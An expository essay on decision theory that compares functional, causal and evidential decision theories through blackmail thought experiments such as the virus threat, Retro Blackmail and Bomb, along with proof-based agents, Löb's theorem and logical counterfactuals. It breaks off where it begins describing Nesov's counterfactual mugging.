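Philosophers had proposed choosing policies well before anyone wrote about UDT. Soares and Fallenstein cite David Gauthier, who argued for it in 1994, and Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, who applied the idea to an infinite decision problem in 2004. They also cite Christopher Meacham's 2010 proposal, which is close to Wei Dai's and under which agents should do what they would have bound themselves to do. Schwarz, who refereed the FDT paper for a philosophy journal, writes in *On Functional Decision Theory* that FDT closely resembles two proposals the manuscript didn't mention, Gauthier's in *Morals by Agreement* and Justin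 Fisher's in "Disposition-Based Decision Theory". Cases like blackmail motivated both, so FDT's verdict on blackmail is not new. Its more distinctive claim is that an agent should also take into account forecasts that depend on its decision function but aren't caused by anything it does.

### When the blackmailer makes mistakes

Bob's limit of D/L on Alice's errors assumes that she threatens everybody who would pay. A real blackmailer may overlook some of them. Let t be the probability that she threatens an agent disposed to pay, and f the probability that she threatens an agent disposed to refuse. The payer loses tD on average and the refuser loses fL, so refusing is the better policy when

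f/t < D/L

This assumes that refusal always brings the damage and that nobody else learns how the agent responded. Only the ratio of f to t matters. If the blackmailer threatens everybody half as often, the losses under both policies halve and the same policy remains better.

For the virus, D/L = 100/150 = 2/3, so refusing is the better policy even against a researcher who forecasts poorly. Suppose the researcher releases the virus against 90% of payers and 50% of refusers. Payers lose $90 million on average, and refusers lose $75 million. Paying would become better only if the researcher released it against more than 60% of refusers.

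In Mechanical Blackmail, D/L is only one in a thousand, so payers do better than refusers even when the blackmailer is right 99% of the time about both kinds of agent. She threatens 99% of payers and 1% of refusers, so payers lose $990 on average and refusers lose $10,000. When a forecaster is equally accurate about both kinds, refusing is better only if her accuracy exceeds L/(D + L), which is 60% for the virus and about 99.9% for Mechanical Blackmail.

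Yudkowsky and Soares give an example in which the blackmailer threatens every payer and mistakenly threatens 0.09% of refusers. Refusing then costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000, so the FDT agent refuses, even when it is holding the letter and knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake. They also give an error rate at which the agent would pay. In at least one copy of the paper this rate is 0.011%, which can't be right, because refusing would then cost only $110 on average. At 0.11% it would cost $1,100, so the printed figure probably has a stray zero.

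An agent will seldom know f to within a tenth of a percentage point. Suppose it is 99% sure that the blackmailer is a perfect forecaster and gives a 1% chance to her choosing targets by tossing a coin. Averaging over the two possibilities gives f = 0.5% and t = 99.5%. With these values, refusing in Mechanical Blackmail costs $5,000 on average and paying costs $995, so the agent pays. The same doubt does not change its policy on the virus.

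The blackmailer also chooses how much to demand. The rule implies that an FDT agent refuses demands above (f/t) × L and pays smaller ones. If f/t is 1% and the damage is $150 million, the agent will pay up to $1.5 million. A CDT agent will pay almost $150 million. Forecasting errors therefore leave an FDT agent open to some extortion, though for much smaller sums. (This gives a blackmailer a reason to ignore forecasts on purpose, which would raise f.)

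The blackmailer's need for profit also limits f. If a share s of her possible targets would pay, she gains stD from the payers and loses (1 − s)fc on the refusers. In both stories c equals L, so if half the targets would pay, she profits only when f/t is below D/L. Forecasting good enough to make the blackmail profitable then also makes refusal the better policy. If 99% of targets would pay, however, she can profit with a ratio up to 99 times higher. A lone refuser in such a population may lose much more than its neighbours, unless many of them run the same code and would start refusing too.

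### The threat has already arrived

Schwarz objects that all this is irrelevant to somebody who is already being blackmailed. In his example, you have committed an indiscretion that would ruin you if it became public, and you can prevent this by paying a blackmailer $1 once. The blackmailer is extremely good, but not infallible, at predicting how people react. You are certain that you will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing would not deter future blackmailers. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. An FDT agent would refuse because agents that refuse seldom get blackmailed, but Schwarz replies that avoiding blackmail is not one of your options.

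Schwarz's example requires a fallible blackmailer. A commenter on his post argued that an FDT agent could never be in this position if the predictor were perfect, and Schwarz answered that he had a fallible one in mind, so some agents who would refuse still get threatened. Being disposed to refuse is an advantage because it makes threats unlikely, but the person in his example has been threatened anyway.

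He also finds FDT's way of valuing an act strange. When an FDT agent considers refusing a very reliable blackmailer, it imagines a scenario in which it was never threatened and so has nothing to refuse. It therefore judges refusing almost entirely by scenarios in which it doesn't refuse.

Schwarz accepts that selfish FDT agents often do better on average than selfish CDT agents. But he prefers to compare the theories by their results across a wide range of decision problems, no matter how the agent came to face them. By that test, paying the $1 is better, since an agent who refuses loses everything. He admits that he can't prove his test is the right one. He also doesn't think the example is much of an objection, because neither side can establish its verdict from premises the other accepts.

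In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Will MacAskill turns the same intuition into a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs. If an agent is certain what state the world is in and what each act will yield, it should choose the act that yields the most. He thinks every plausible decision theory has to agree, because there is nothing to average over in such a case. An agent that is certain the incriminating program is running can lose $1,000 by paying or $1,000,000 by refusing, so under the principle it should pay. The principle also rules out refusing any other threat once the agent is certain that refusal will bring greater damage.

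In Bomb, MacAskill's example against FDT, you have to take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Left contains a live bomb, and if you take that box you will burn slowly to death. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. A predictor, now long dead, simulated you to find out which box you would choose, and put a bomb in Left if and only if she predicted Right. Her failure rate is one in a trillion trillion. She left a note saying that she predicted you would take Right and therefore put the bomb in Left. You are the last person in the universe, your life is happy, and no one will ever predict you again.

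An FDT agent takes Left, because a policy of taking Left leads to a bomb once in 10²⁴ cases, while taking Right costs $100. Left is better on average unless the agent values its life at more than $10²⁶. This is the f/t rule again, with D = $100, L = the value of the agent's life, f = 10⁻²⁴ and t close to 1.

Bomb has the same structure as Mechanical Blackmail, except that there is no blackmailer. Readers who favor refusing blackmail may partly want to stop extortionists from profiting, a motive that doesn't apply in Bomb. MacAskill considers FDT's recommendation in Bomb much less plausible than even the worst recommendations of CDT and EDT. He expects the objection that nobody should be completely certain of anything in the world, and replies that a similar principle for near-certainty would serve him just as well.

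MacAskill doesn't specify whether the simulated person also read the note. If they did, a person disposed to take Left who reads it is almost certainly the simulation, because the real person would hardly ever find such a note. *A Trilemma Regarding Newcomblike Problems*, a blog post that defends FDT, closes this gap by changing the rule so that the predictor considers both what you would do if you learned that there is a bomb and what you would do if you learned that there isn't. She puts the bomb in Left if you would take Right in either case. She doesn't need to run a simulation to work this out, and the FDT agent still takes Left.

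### Making bad outcomes impossible

In an exchange MIRI published, an anonymous correspondent suspects that puzzles about perfect predictors contradict themselves. Soares replies that every decision involves reasoning about contradictions, because a deterministic program will take only one of its options, and a full description of the program rules out the others. If a program reliably takes the best option, then its taking a worse one would be a contradiction. In his view, the whole point of running a decision theory is to make bad futures impossible, or at least very unlikely.

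Soares's example is the termite letter, but the argument also applies to the virus. Before deciding whether to release the virus, the researcher imagines that it is out and that the agent has the message. If the agent would refuse, this scenario contradicts the stipulation that the researcher releases the virus only against agents that pay, so it remains imaginary. If the agent would pay, the scenario is consistent, and the researcher can bring it about. Soares writes that "forcing the contradiction never works, but it always would've worked", meaning that an agent can't escape a real threat by refusing, but what it would do in the imagined one determines whether a real one follows.

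This explains well why perfect predictors leave refusers alone, but it doesn't fully answer Schwarz and MacAskill, whose predictors are fallible. A fallible predictor can threaten a refuser by mistake without any contradiction, and refusing then brings ruin. The remaining argument for refusing is that it does better on average. Schwarz accepts this but denies that it settles what to do.

The correspondent similarly argues that FDT is best before the event, but that a person who cares about their own life from now on should do whatever is best given what they have learned. Soares replies that anybody who can commit themselves should commit now to follow FDT in every problem that begins in the future. He says that he has made this commitment himself and can simply act on it, much as people keep promises. Some people may find the immediate gain too tempting, which he compares to lacking the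 will to follow a correct moral theory.

### What it costs to keep guaranteed payoffs

*A Trilemma Regarding Newcomblike Problems* challenges MacAskill's principle directly, partly by answering the complaint that an FDT agent in Bomb dies "every time", since the example stipulates that the predictor got it wrong. The post compares this to offering a bet on a fair coin that pays $100 on heads and costs $10 on tails, then adding that the coin will land tails. It would be silly to criticise a theory for taking that bet on the ground that it loses every time. The comparison is only partly fair, because the person in front of the boxes has read the note, while the person who takes the bet doesn't know how the coin will land.

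A better argument is that keeping the principle also has a drawback. It uses a case from the philosopher Jack Spencer, in which a very accurate predictor has filled three boxes. Box 3 always contains $40. If she predicted that you would take Box 3, she put $50 in each of the other two. If she predicted that you would take Box 1, she left it empty and put $100 in Box 2. If she predicted Box 2, she did the reverse.

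A CDT agent reasons that the contents are already fixed and that Boxes 1 and 2 contain $100 between them, so at least one of them has an expected value of $50 or more. The agent therefore never takes the certain $40. The predictor usually foresees which box the agent will take, so the agent usually leaves with nothing.

Now suppose the agent can choose between $20 and a turn at the boxes before the predictor makes her forecast. It knows it would probably get nothing from the boxes, so it takes the $20, although it could have taken $40 from them. The post makes the stakes as dramatic as MacAskill's, so a CDT agent chooses to burn to death when it could have had a cookie.

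The post argues that, given some background assumptions about preferences, no theory can satisfy all of these requirements:

- Choose the better of two certain results. FDT agents violate this requirement, which is close to Guaranteed Payoffs.
- Don't settle for a certain result when another option would let you secure a better one. CDT agents violate this one, as the $20 shows.
- Prefer an act that is better whatever the facts outside your influence turn out to be. EDT agents violate this one when they take one box in Newcomb's problem.

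A CDT agent could get the $40 by planning to take Box 3 and then sticking to the plan. But a defender of CDT who recommends this is asking agents to carry out plans that no longer look best when the time comes, which is also what an agent does when it refuses the blackmail letter. The case shows that the requirement MacAskill treats as obvious conflicts with others that seem about as obvious. It doesn't prove that FDT is right, because someone may still think that forgoing $20 is a much smaller fault than walking into a fire, and that making the prizes more dramatic doesn't change this.

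### Refusal as keeping a commitment

One can also defend refusal as keeping a commitment, without claiming that it is the rational act. FDT then becomes a theory of which commitments it would have been good to make. An agent that accepts the theory makes one general commitment, as early as it can, to do what FDT recommends. When the letter comes, it refuses because of that commitment, just as someone may get up early because they decided to the night before. It can still agree with Schwarz that paying would now be better for it.

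MacAskill points out that a theory can evaluate acts, rules, characters or dispositions, and can evaluate one of these in terms of another. A rule-consequentialist, for example, judges rules by their consequences and acts by whether they conform to good rules, so the right act need not be the one with the best consequences. MacAskill complains that Yudkowsky and Soares don't make clear which of these FDT evaluates. On the commitment reading, FDT judges dispositions by their average results and acts by whether they fit the best disposition.

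The practical advice stays the same, including to take Left in Bomb. Whether a human could keep such a commitment in front of a live bomb is a question for psychology. If someone never made the commitment and is already holding the letter, the reading gives them no reason to refuse.

Gauthier held a more moderate view, according to *A Trilemma Regarding Newcomblike Problems*. He thought it rational to abandon a commitment if keeping it would leave you worse off than never having made it. In the transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem, an agent that follows this rule takes only the full box, because its commitment has made it rich. In Bomb, it abandons its commitment and pays the $100.

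This sensible-looking compromise seems to fail against blackmail. An agent holding the letter would lose $1,000,000 by keeping its commitment and would have lost only $1,000 without one, so the rule allows it to pay. A blackmailer who can predict this has no reason to leave the agent alone, so the exception that would save the agent from a rare disaster also makes it a target.

### Applying the rule to the $1 case

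FDT is closer to Schwarz's intuition than his example suggests. He doesn't put a figure on the ruin, but suppose it is equivalent to losing $1,000,000, so that D/L is one in a million. If the blackmailer threatens every payer and mistakenly threatens one refuser in 100,000, refusing costs $10 on average and paying costs $1, so an FDT agent pays, as Schwarz thinks it should.

A commenter on *On Functional Decision Theory* pointed this out in October 2022, adding that FDT also specifies how small a demand must be for the agent to pay it. Schwarz agreed that FDT may recommend paying, depending on how fallible the blackmailer is, but correctly maintained that a blackmailer could still be reliable enough for FDT to recommend refusing. If she mistakenly threatens one refuser in ten million, refusing costs 10 cents on average, less than the dollar demanded. The FDT agent therefore refuses, even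 though this means accepting ruin to save a dollar in the rare case where it is threatened anyway.

It would be very hard to learn that a blackmailer is this reliable. To be 95% confident from her record alone that she threatens fewer than one refuser in a million, one would need to see her deal with about three million refusers without a mistake. No human blackmailer has a record like that. One who can run an exact copy of a program on the exact letter might be that accurate, but any doubt about whether she did so counts towards f. Similarly, under FDT, someone in Bomb who values their life at $10 million should take Left only if the chance of a mistake is below one in 100,000. Outside a thought experiment, the chance that the note is a hoax or that the reader has misunderstood the rules would usually be higher than that.

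A policy of refusing can never save more than the demand, which is $1 in Schwarz's example and $100 in Bomb. Both examples combine a tiny saving with an enormous loss, so they offer very little reason to refuse. The virus is a fairer test because refusing can save up to $100 million on average, it is the better policy against any forecaster who is right more than 60% of the time, and a mistaken threat costs a refuser only $50 million more than paying would. Guaranteed Payoffs still requires an agent that is certain the virus is out to pay the $100 million, so anyone who relies on the principle in Bomb has to accept that result too.

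## The blackmailer who holds the agent's original source code

A CDT agent can protect itself against the virus by binding itself to refuse before the researcher reads its code. In Retro Blackmail, Soares and Fallenstein block this escape by giving the researcher the code first. The sums are the same as before: $100 million for paying and at least $150 million for refusing. Events happen in this order:

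1. The researcher gets a copy of the agent's original source code.
2. The agent, which knows this, has an opportunity to rewrite itself.
3. The researcher works out from the original code what the agent did with that opportunity and whether it would now pay. If confident that it would, the researcher releases the virus.
4. The agent receives the message and has a day to pay.

At step 2, a CDT agent declines to install a patch that would make it refuse all such demands, even though installing it seems sensible. If the agent did install the patch, anyone who read the original code could deduce that the program patches itself when it gets the chance, and the researcher would not release the virus.

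### Why a CDT agent declines the patch

The researcher reasons about an instance of the original program, which faces the same choice about the patch as the agent does. Nothing the agent does at step 2 has any causal effect on that instance, so a CDT agent treats the instance's choice as a fixed fact that it happens not to know. The possible losses then look like this:

| Instance in the forecast | Agent installs the patch | Agent declines the patch |
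|---|---|---|
| Installs the patch | no virus, loses nothing | no virus, loses nothing |
| Declines the patch | virus, refuses, loses $150 million | virus, pays, loses $100 million |

By this reckoning, the patch never helps and costs $50 million if the instance declines it, so the agent should be willing to pay up to q × $50 million to avoid the patch, where q is the probability that the instance declines. Soares and Fallenstein say in a note that q could consistently be 1, depending on how one draws the causal graph, and that the agent would then pay $49 million to prevent the patch (presumably a figure chosen to be just below the exact limit of $50 million). Such an agent would still pay the blackmailer $100 million afterward.

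Self-knowledge makes this worse, because an agent that understands its own reasoning expects the instance to reason the same way and decline, which pushes q towards 1. The agent can foresee the blackmail in detail and still regard the patch as harmful. Soares and Fallenstein add that the agent would decline the patch even if somebody offered it before the theft, because the researcher will be reading the original version regardless of any later change.

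The argument requires that the researcher never look at the patched agent. If the agent could show its new code to the researcher before step 3, installing the patch would change the forecast, and CDT would recommend the patch. A blackmailer who understands this has a reason to work from the old copy and ignore anything the agent sends.

### The successor a CDT agent would choose

Soares and Fallenstein use a game between copies to work out which decision theory a CDT agent would choose if it could freely rewrite itself, and whether self-modification would make up for a poor starting theory.

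In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. A CDT agent can rewrite itself at time 1, somebody copies it at time 2, both copies can rewrite themselves at time 3, and they play each other at time 4. At time 1, CDT recommends that the agent rewrite itself to cooperate, because both copies will inherit the change and the agent's payoff will rise from 1 to 2. At time 3, each copy regards the other's choice as independent of its own, so CDT recommends leaving the code alone and defecting.

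In general, CDT at time t recommends becoming an agent that always does what would have been best according to a causal counterfactual constructed at t. People often call this successor "Son of CDT" in online discussions. It does well in every Newcomb-like problem that begins after t. If a researcher copies its code after t, it refuses to pay, and the researcher foresees this and makes no threat. But it pays if the researcher copied the code before t, as the original CDT agent would have.

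The successor's policy therefore always depends on when the agent rewrote itself. Two CDT agents with the same goals that rewrite themselves a week apart will respond differently to a blackmailer who copied both of them in between. Rewriting sooner helps, but no program can rewrite itself before its original code exists. Its programmers can build in the protection from the start, because what they write causes what a thief later reads. CDT therefore advises the programmers to build an agent that refuses retro-blackmail, but advises an agent built without that protection not to add it.

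A defender of CDT can accept that the value of Son of CDT depends on when the agent builds it. Schwarz agrees that binding oneself before a prediction is worthwhile, but he describes the bound self as an automaton that carries out a plan and no longer makes decisions. On this view, Son of CDT is a useful machine rather than a rival account of rational choice, so its dependence on timing is unsurprising. This seems consistent, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to leave a CDT agent to repair itself.

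### Policies chosen with causal counterfactuals

Choosing a policy before the message arrives was enough to defeat the ordinary virus threat, even for an updateless CDT agent. It isn't enough here. Let p be the probability that the researcher, reading the original code, forecasts payment. The agent's present policy has no causal effect on that code, so p is the same whichever policy it considers:

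- A policy of paying loses p × $100 million on average.
- A policy of refusing loses p × $150 million on average.

Paying is better for every p above zero. In the ordinary case, the researcher reads the code after the agent has settled its policy, so a policy of refusing reduces p to zero. Besides ignoring the observation, the agent therefore has to treat the forecast as varying with its choice, even though the choice doesn't cause the forecast.

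Soares and Fallenstein conclude that the agent needs logical counterfactuals, but Retro Blackmail shows only that it needs something beyond causal ones. An EDT agent at step 2 would install the patch, because doing so is excellent evidence that the instance in the forecast also installs it. An agent that chose its policy evidentially would refuse for a similar reason. The argument for logical counterfactuals therefore also depends on the objections to evidential ones, such as the cosmic-ray case.

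A CDT agent might also refuse the blackmail if it thinks it could be a simulation. Suppose the researcher forecasts by running the old code on the message, and the agent reading the message assigns probability s to being that simulation. Suppose also that it cares only about the real agent's money. If it is the simulation, refusing prevents the release, saving at least $100 million. If it is the real agent, refusing costs an extra $50 million. Refusing is then better under plain CDT whenever s × 100 exceeds (1 − s) × 50, or s is above one third. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) is about the general question, where the ex ante optimal policy is the one that looks best before any observation. As with Treutlein's defence of EDT, the simple version of this argument fails if the researcher reads the code and never runs it.

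### Whether functional decision theory is stable

An FDT agent refuses to pay in Retro Blackmail. It reasons that its decision function returns the same output in itself and in the instance the researcher studies. If that output is "refuse", it expects to lose nothing, and if it is "pay", it expects to lose $100 million. It would also install the patch if it needed one.

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT is "so far as we know, reflectively stable in fair problems". They don't prove this, but it seems plausible. If the outcome depends only on how an agent behaves, the agent could match any replacement by behaving as the replacement would. An FDT agent that chooses whole policies has already considered every pattern of behaviour open to it, so a replacement can at best do equally well.

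This argument works only if the outcome depends solely on the agent's behaviour. Thinking takes time and electricity on any real computer, so an agent might replace FDT with a rule that gives the same answers with less computation. An FDT agent should also convert to EDT if doing so wins the mind reader's $1 million. Problems like these are unfair by Yudkowsky and Soares's informal test, so they don't refute the claim, but they show that it is narrower than it sounds. The claim also can't yet be proved, because nobody has formally defined fairness.

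Stability is also weak evidence that a theory is right, since a program whose only rule is "never change this rule" is perfectly stable. Yudkowsky and Soares argue for FDT mainly on the basis of how much FDT agents gain, and they say they don't yet know whether FDT is optimal, or even how to define optimality formally.

A blackmailer who holds an agent's old source code may still be able to exploit the agent after it switches to FDT. Suppose programmers release a CDT agent, the researcher copies its code, and the programmers later replace its decision theory with FDT, which the researcher doesn't foresee. The researcher predicts from the CDT code that the agent will pay, and releases the virus. Because that prediction didn't depend on the new decision function, under FDT the agent should treat the release as fixed regardless of its choice and pay the $100 million. FDT protects an agent only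 against predictions that depend on the agent's own decision function.

### Supposing that an algorithm returns something else

The FDT agent's reasoning depends on the logical supposition that if its algorithm returned "refuse", every instance of that algorithm would too. Soares and Fallenstein call this the second idea behind UDT, after policy selection, and credit Yudkowsky and the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn with discovering it independently.

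A deterministic algorithm returns only one output on a given input, so it is logically impossible for it to return any other. Philosophers call conditionals that begin with an impossibility counterpossibles, and the orthodox view is that they are all true. That view would be useless to an agent deciding whether to pay, because if the agent in fact refuses, "if I paid, I would lose nothing" and "if I paid, I would lose everything" would both be true.

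Some counterpossibles seem to be false. Jenny (2018), in *Counterpossibles in Science*, takes examples from the theory of computation. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary formula of logic is valid or whether an arbitrary program will eventually halt. Jenny holds that if the validity problem were decidable, the halting problem would be too. But it is false that arithmetical truth would then be decidable, because that is a harder problem. Jenny develops a theory on which the first conditional is true and the second false, so impossible suppositions needn't be meaningless. But the theory covers claims about which problems could be solved given a solution to another, and a blackmailed agent needs to know how other programs would behave if its own returned something else.

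Yudkowsky and Soares would ideally give FDT an operator called "true", which takes a logical sentence and changes the agent's probabilities to describe a scenario where the sentence holds. They could then ask, for instance, how likely the Riemann hypothesis would be if the twin prime conjecture were false. They don't know how to define this operator, so they require someone to give the agent a graph of what depends on what. They call working out that graph from observation "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of FDT. *Cheating Death in Damascus* adds that a full specification of FDT needs a notion of similarity between algorithms.

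Soares and Fallenstein explain that the graph is hard to draw because an agent would have to recognise its own algorithm even when somebody has written it in another programming language or deliberately obscured it. The agent would also have to account for inexact copies, such as an opponent that does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. The graph should show that opponent's act as depending partly on the agent's algorithm and partly on chance. Other programs may follow a rough model of the agent's algorithm without ever referring to the algorithm itself, as most real blackmailers would. Nobody has a general way to work out how much a forecast from such a model would change if the algorithm's output were different.

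Yudkowsky and Soares reject a variant in which the agent tries to avoid impossible suppositions by asking what would happen if it used a different decision function. The predictor forecasts the function the agent really uses, so the agent would have to imagine the predictor forecasting as if that function behaved like the substitute, which is the same impossible supposition.

They nevertheless call the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical", since mathematicians reason comfortably about unproved conjectures, and people are fairly good at thinking about what others will predict. The comparison with conjectures is only partly reassuring, because a mathematician who wonders what would follow if a conjecture were false usually doesn't know whether it is. But an agent may know exactly what its algorithm returns and still have to compare that output with the alternatives.

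### Choosing a policy by searching for proofs

Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, discuss two approaches, one with graphs and one with proofs. The proof-based approach avoids the need for a graph. It treats the environment as a program E(), which returns an outcome, and the agent as a program A(), which returns a policy. The algorithm then searches for proofs in Peano arithmetic, a standard formal theory of the whole numbers that can also express facts about programs:

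```
for each outcome, from best to worst:
    for each policy:
        if arithmetic proves "A() = policy → E() = outcome":
            return policy
return the alphabetically first policy
```

For Retro Blackmail, Soares and Fallenstein use the outcomes [0, −100, −150], in millions of dollars, and the policies {Pay, Refuse}. They leave out the chance to install a patch, because the algorithm doesn't need it. One can write the environment like this:

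```
forecast = A()
if forecast = Refuse: return 0
act = A()
if act = Pay: return -100
return -150
```

The search goes as follows:

1. It starts with the outcome 0 and the policy Pay, and looks for a proof of "A() = Pay → E() = 0". If A() returns Pay, the researcher forecasts payment, releases the virus, and the agent pays, so E() returns −100. The search finds no proof.
2. It keeps the outcome 0 and moves on to Refuse. If A() returns Refuse, the researcher forecasts a refusal and E() returns 0 at once. This is easy to prove.
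3. It returns Refuse and stops, without ever considering −100 or −150.

The environment runs A() twice, once in the researcher's forecast and once in the agent. Arithmetic proves that both runs return the same value, so the last line of E(), which returns −150, is unreachable. A CDT agent in effect changes the second run while holding the first fixed at Pay, so it compares −100 with the unreachable −150.

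The algorithm works without anyone specifying which part of the environment is the agent. Even if the researcher's copy is in a strange programming language, or the forecast is buried in a long calculation, a proof that refusing leads to 0 will include the steps needed to recognise the copy. Soares and Fallenstein consider this a major advantage over the graphs.

### Where the proof search fails

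No program can check in general whether a proof exists, because the search may go on forever. The algorithm therefore needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether such a search would end. Soares and Fallenstein think this is forgivable because the algorithm is meant to define the best policy, not to serve as a practical program.

Chance is a more serious problem. Suppose the researcher releases the virus against every agent that would pay and, by mistake, against 1% of those that would refuse. The search can no longer find a proof that refusing leads to 0, so it moves on to −100, finds a proof that paying leads there, and returns Pay. The agent gives up $100 million to avoid an average loss of $1.5 million. Rewriting E() to return average losses would let the search find the right answer, but only if somebody has already put the correct probabilities into the program.

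Acts that an agent provably doesn't take can also mislead the search. Let A() be a program that always returns Refuse. Arithmetic proves that A() does not return Pay. Anything follows from a contradiction, so arithmetic also proves "if A() returns Pay, E() returns 0", and every other sentence that begins the same way. The search tries Pay first, finds this proof, and returns Pay as the program's best policy. In Soares and Fallenstein's example, the payoffs are 3 for High, 2 for Med and 1 for Low, and the program always returns Low. The search may return Med as its best policy.

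The fault disappears when A() is the search algorithm itself, examining an environment that contains it. (A program can refer to its own code by a standard technique called quining.) Suppose arithmetic could prove that the algorithm doesn't return Pay. It could then also prove that paying leads to 0. The algorithm would find that proof in step 1 and return Pay, and arithmetic could prove that it did, which would make arithmetic inconsistent. So if arithmetic is consistent, it can't prove that the algorithm doesn't return Pay, and the search passes over Pay for the right reason.

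The protection comes from the algorithm's perverse rule of doing anything it proves it won't do. Agents without this rule can go wrong even in trivial choices. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent choosing between $5 and $10. It looks for a proof that taking the $5 leads to some amount x, taking the $10 leads to some amount y, and x is greater than y. If it finds one, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Given enough time to search, it always takes the $5.

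The reason is Löb's theorem. If arithmetic proves "if P is provable, then P is true", it also proves P. Let P be "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing". If P is provable, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5. The first half of P is then true, and the second half is true because the agent doesn't take the $10. So if P is provable, it is true. Arithmetic can prove this, so by Löb's theorem it proves P. The agent therefore finds the proof and takes the $5 instead of the $10.

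The same thing can happen with the virus. Take an agent that refuses by default and pays only if it can prove that refusing would cost it more. Let P be "if it pays it loses $100 million, and if it refuses it loses $150 million". If the agent finds a proof of P, it pays, which makes the first half of P true and the second half vacuously true. By the same steps P is provable, so the agent would pay despite its default, and its proof would be valid.

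Demski and Garrabrant consider several repairs. Looking for short proofs first works in the simplest version, but spurious proofs can be short too, and they don't get much longer when the environment becomes harder to predict. Adding uncertainty often fails, because an agent that is 95% sure of facing this choice can make the same mistake within that 95%. Another repair forces the agent to try every act occasionally, at moments it can't predict, so that it learns what each one leads to. But it learns only what happens when it acts out of character, which may differ from what happens when everybody expects the act. Demski and Garrabrant's example is a security guard whose employer can read his character. He might get away with a single unpredictable theft, but his employer would fire him if he were generally willing to steal. A blackmail target that normally pays would be misled in a similar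 way. On the rare occasions when it refused without warning, the virus would already be out and it would lose $150 million, so it would learn to keep paying.

A designer can also build the perverse feature in deliberately. The agent first checks whether it can prove that it won't take some action, and if it can, it takes that action immediately. Researchers call this playing chicken with the universe. MIRI's *New report* (2014) announced a paper by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen on agents that search for proofs in a simple order known to them. He gives an algorithm that predicts what such agents do, and shows that playing chicken is the only way to guarantee that they act optimally.

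This leaves open what would happen if the trivial program paid. Soares and Fallenstein ask how complex a decision algorithm must be before it counts as an agent, and whether a rock with "Low" written on it is one. They also point out that a version that weighed probabilities would have to condition on its algorithm returning something it doesn't return. That event has probability zero, so this version would have the same problem EDT has with acts an agent is certain not to take. Even a complete set of proofs doesn't guarantee a good result, since Soares and Fallenstein describe a number game in which the algorithm loses to a stubborn human.

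### Predicting an agent that predicts back

A common objection is that these blackmailers are impossible. To know what the agent will do, the researcher must predict a program's behavior, and no method can tell for every program whether it will halt. The problem seems worse if the agent is also trying to predict the researcher, because each must then simulate the other simulating them, and so on, and neither ever finishes.

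The first half of the objection is too weak. The halting problem rules out a method that works on every program, but the researcher needs to predict only one, and its designers presumably made sure that it reaches a decision. A CDT agent is especially easy to predict. It pays because $100 million is less than $150 million, and anyone can work that out without running its code.

The regress is a problem for agents that simulate each other, but they can instead reason about each other's code, as a mathematician can prove that a program always returns an even number without running it. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for programs with limited memory and speed, and uses it to show that such programs can cooperate by proving things about each other.

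In the basic version, two programs play the Prisoner's Dilemma once, and each cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will. If there were a proof that both cooperate, each would find it and cooperate. By Löb's theorem, there is such a proof, so both cooperate. The same theorem costs Demski and Garrabrant's agent $5. In earlier results of this kind, each program checked whether the other's code was identical to its own, so a trivial difference would prevent cooperation. Critch describes cooperation through proofs as much more robust, because it doesn't depend on how the other program is written.

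For blackmail, the reply is less complete. Suppose the researcher releases the virus if and only if arithmetic proves that the agent pays. To be sure that refusing is safe, the agent has to prove "if I refuse, there is no proof that I pay", which is equivalent to "if there is a proof that I pay, then I pay". By Löb's theorem, arithmetic can prove that sentence only if it proves that the agent pays. An agent that refused because of such a proof would therefore make arithmetic inconsistent, so the agent will never find one.

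Soares and Fallenstein warn of this kind of failure, saying that arithmetic may be too weak if others are searching for proofs about what UDT will do. The agent can avoid the failure by using a stronger theory, which assumes that whatever ordinary arithmetic proves is true. The sentence it needs then follows immediately. But this works only if the agent's theory is stronger than the researcher's, and the researcher could adopt a stronger theory too.

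So agents can predict each other without an infinite regress, though not in every case. When prediction fails, the target may even benefit, because the researcher releases the virus only when quite sure the target will pay, and can't be that sure without predicting the target's response.

### Formal work since 2024

Recent work has made other kinds of counterfactuals more precise, but none of it seems to supply the logical counterfactuals that FDT needs. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) represents a problem as a set of equations, one for each variable that depends on others. To find what would happen if a variable had a certain value, one deletes its equation and substitutes the value into the other equations, which has the same effect as Pearl's do operator. Doing this to the agent's act in Retro Blackmail leaves the old code and the researcher's forecast unchanged,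 so the method gives CDT's answer.

The same operation would give FDT's answer if it were applied to a variable for the output of the agent's algorithm, as in Yudkowsky and Soares's graph. But someone would already have to know which equations that variable belongs in.

*Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) proposes axioms for counterfactual probabilities. It grants that nobody can check counterfactuals against the real world without assumptions, but argues that a rigorous theory of them is still worth having. *On the Proof-Theoretic Structure of Counterfactual Inference* (Więckowski, 2025) gives rules for reasoning from counterfactual assumptions without appealing to possible worlds. These rules may be a more natural starting point for suppositions that are true in no possible world, but they cover counterfactual inference in general and don't specify how a blackmailer's forecast would change.

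*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a post that defends FDT, reports a critic's argument that logical counterfactuals can never be well defined, and leaves the matter to specialists. Soares and Fallenstein themselves say it is unclear whether a satisfactory account of logical counterfactuals is possible. They suggest that if nobody finds one in time, designers might ask a capable system to work out which decision theory humans would have chosen after longer thought. The designers would then have to trust the system's judgement, and they could not assume that a system built on CDT would want to adopt that theory.

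## What else the same reasoning commits an agent to

An agent that chooses whole policies refuses to pay even when the virus is out, because refusing was the best policy before the message arrived. By the same reasoning, it should follow whichever policy was best in advance even when nobody is threatening it and the policy means giving money away.

### The counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov described such a case in *Counterfactual Mugging*, a 2009 LessWrong post. A being called Omega, which never lies and can predict what people would do, tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks you for $100. On heads, it gives you $10,000 if you would have paid the $100 on tails. You learn about this only afterwards, when Omega explains the rules and tells you that the coin landed tails.

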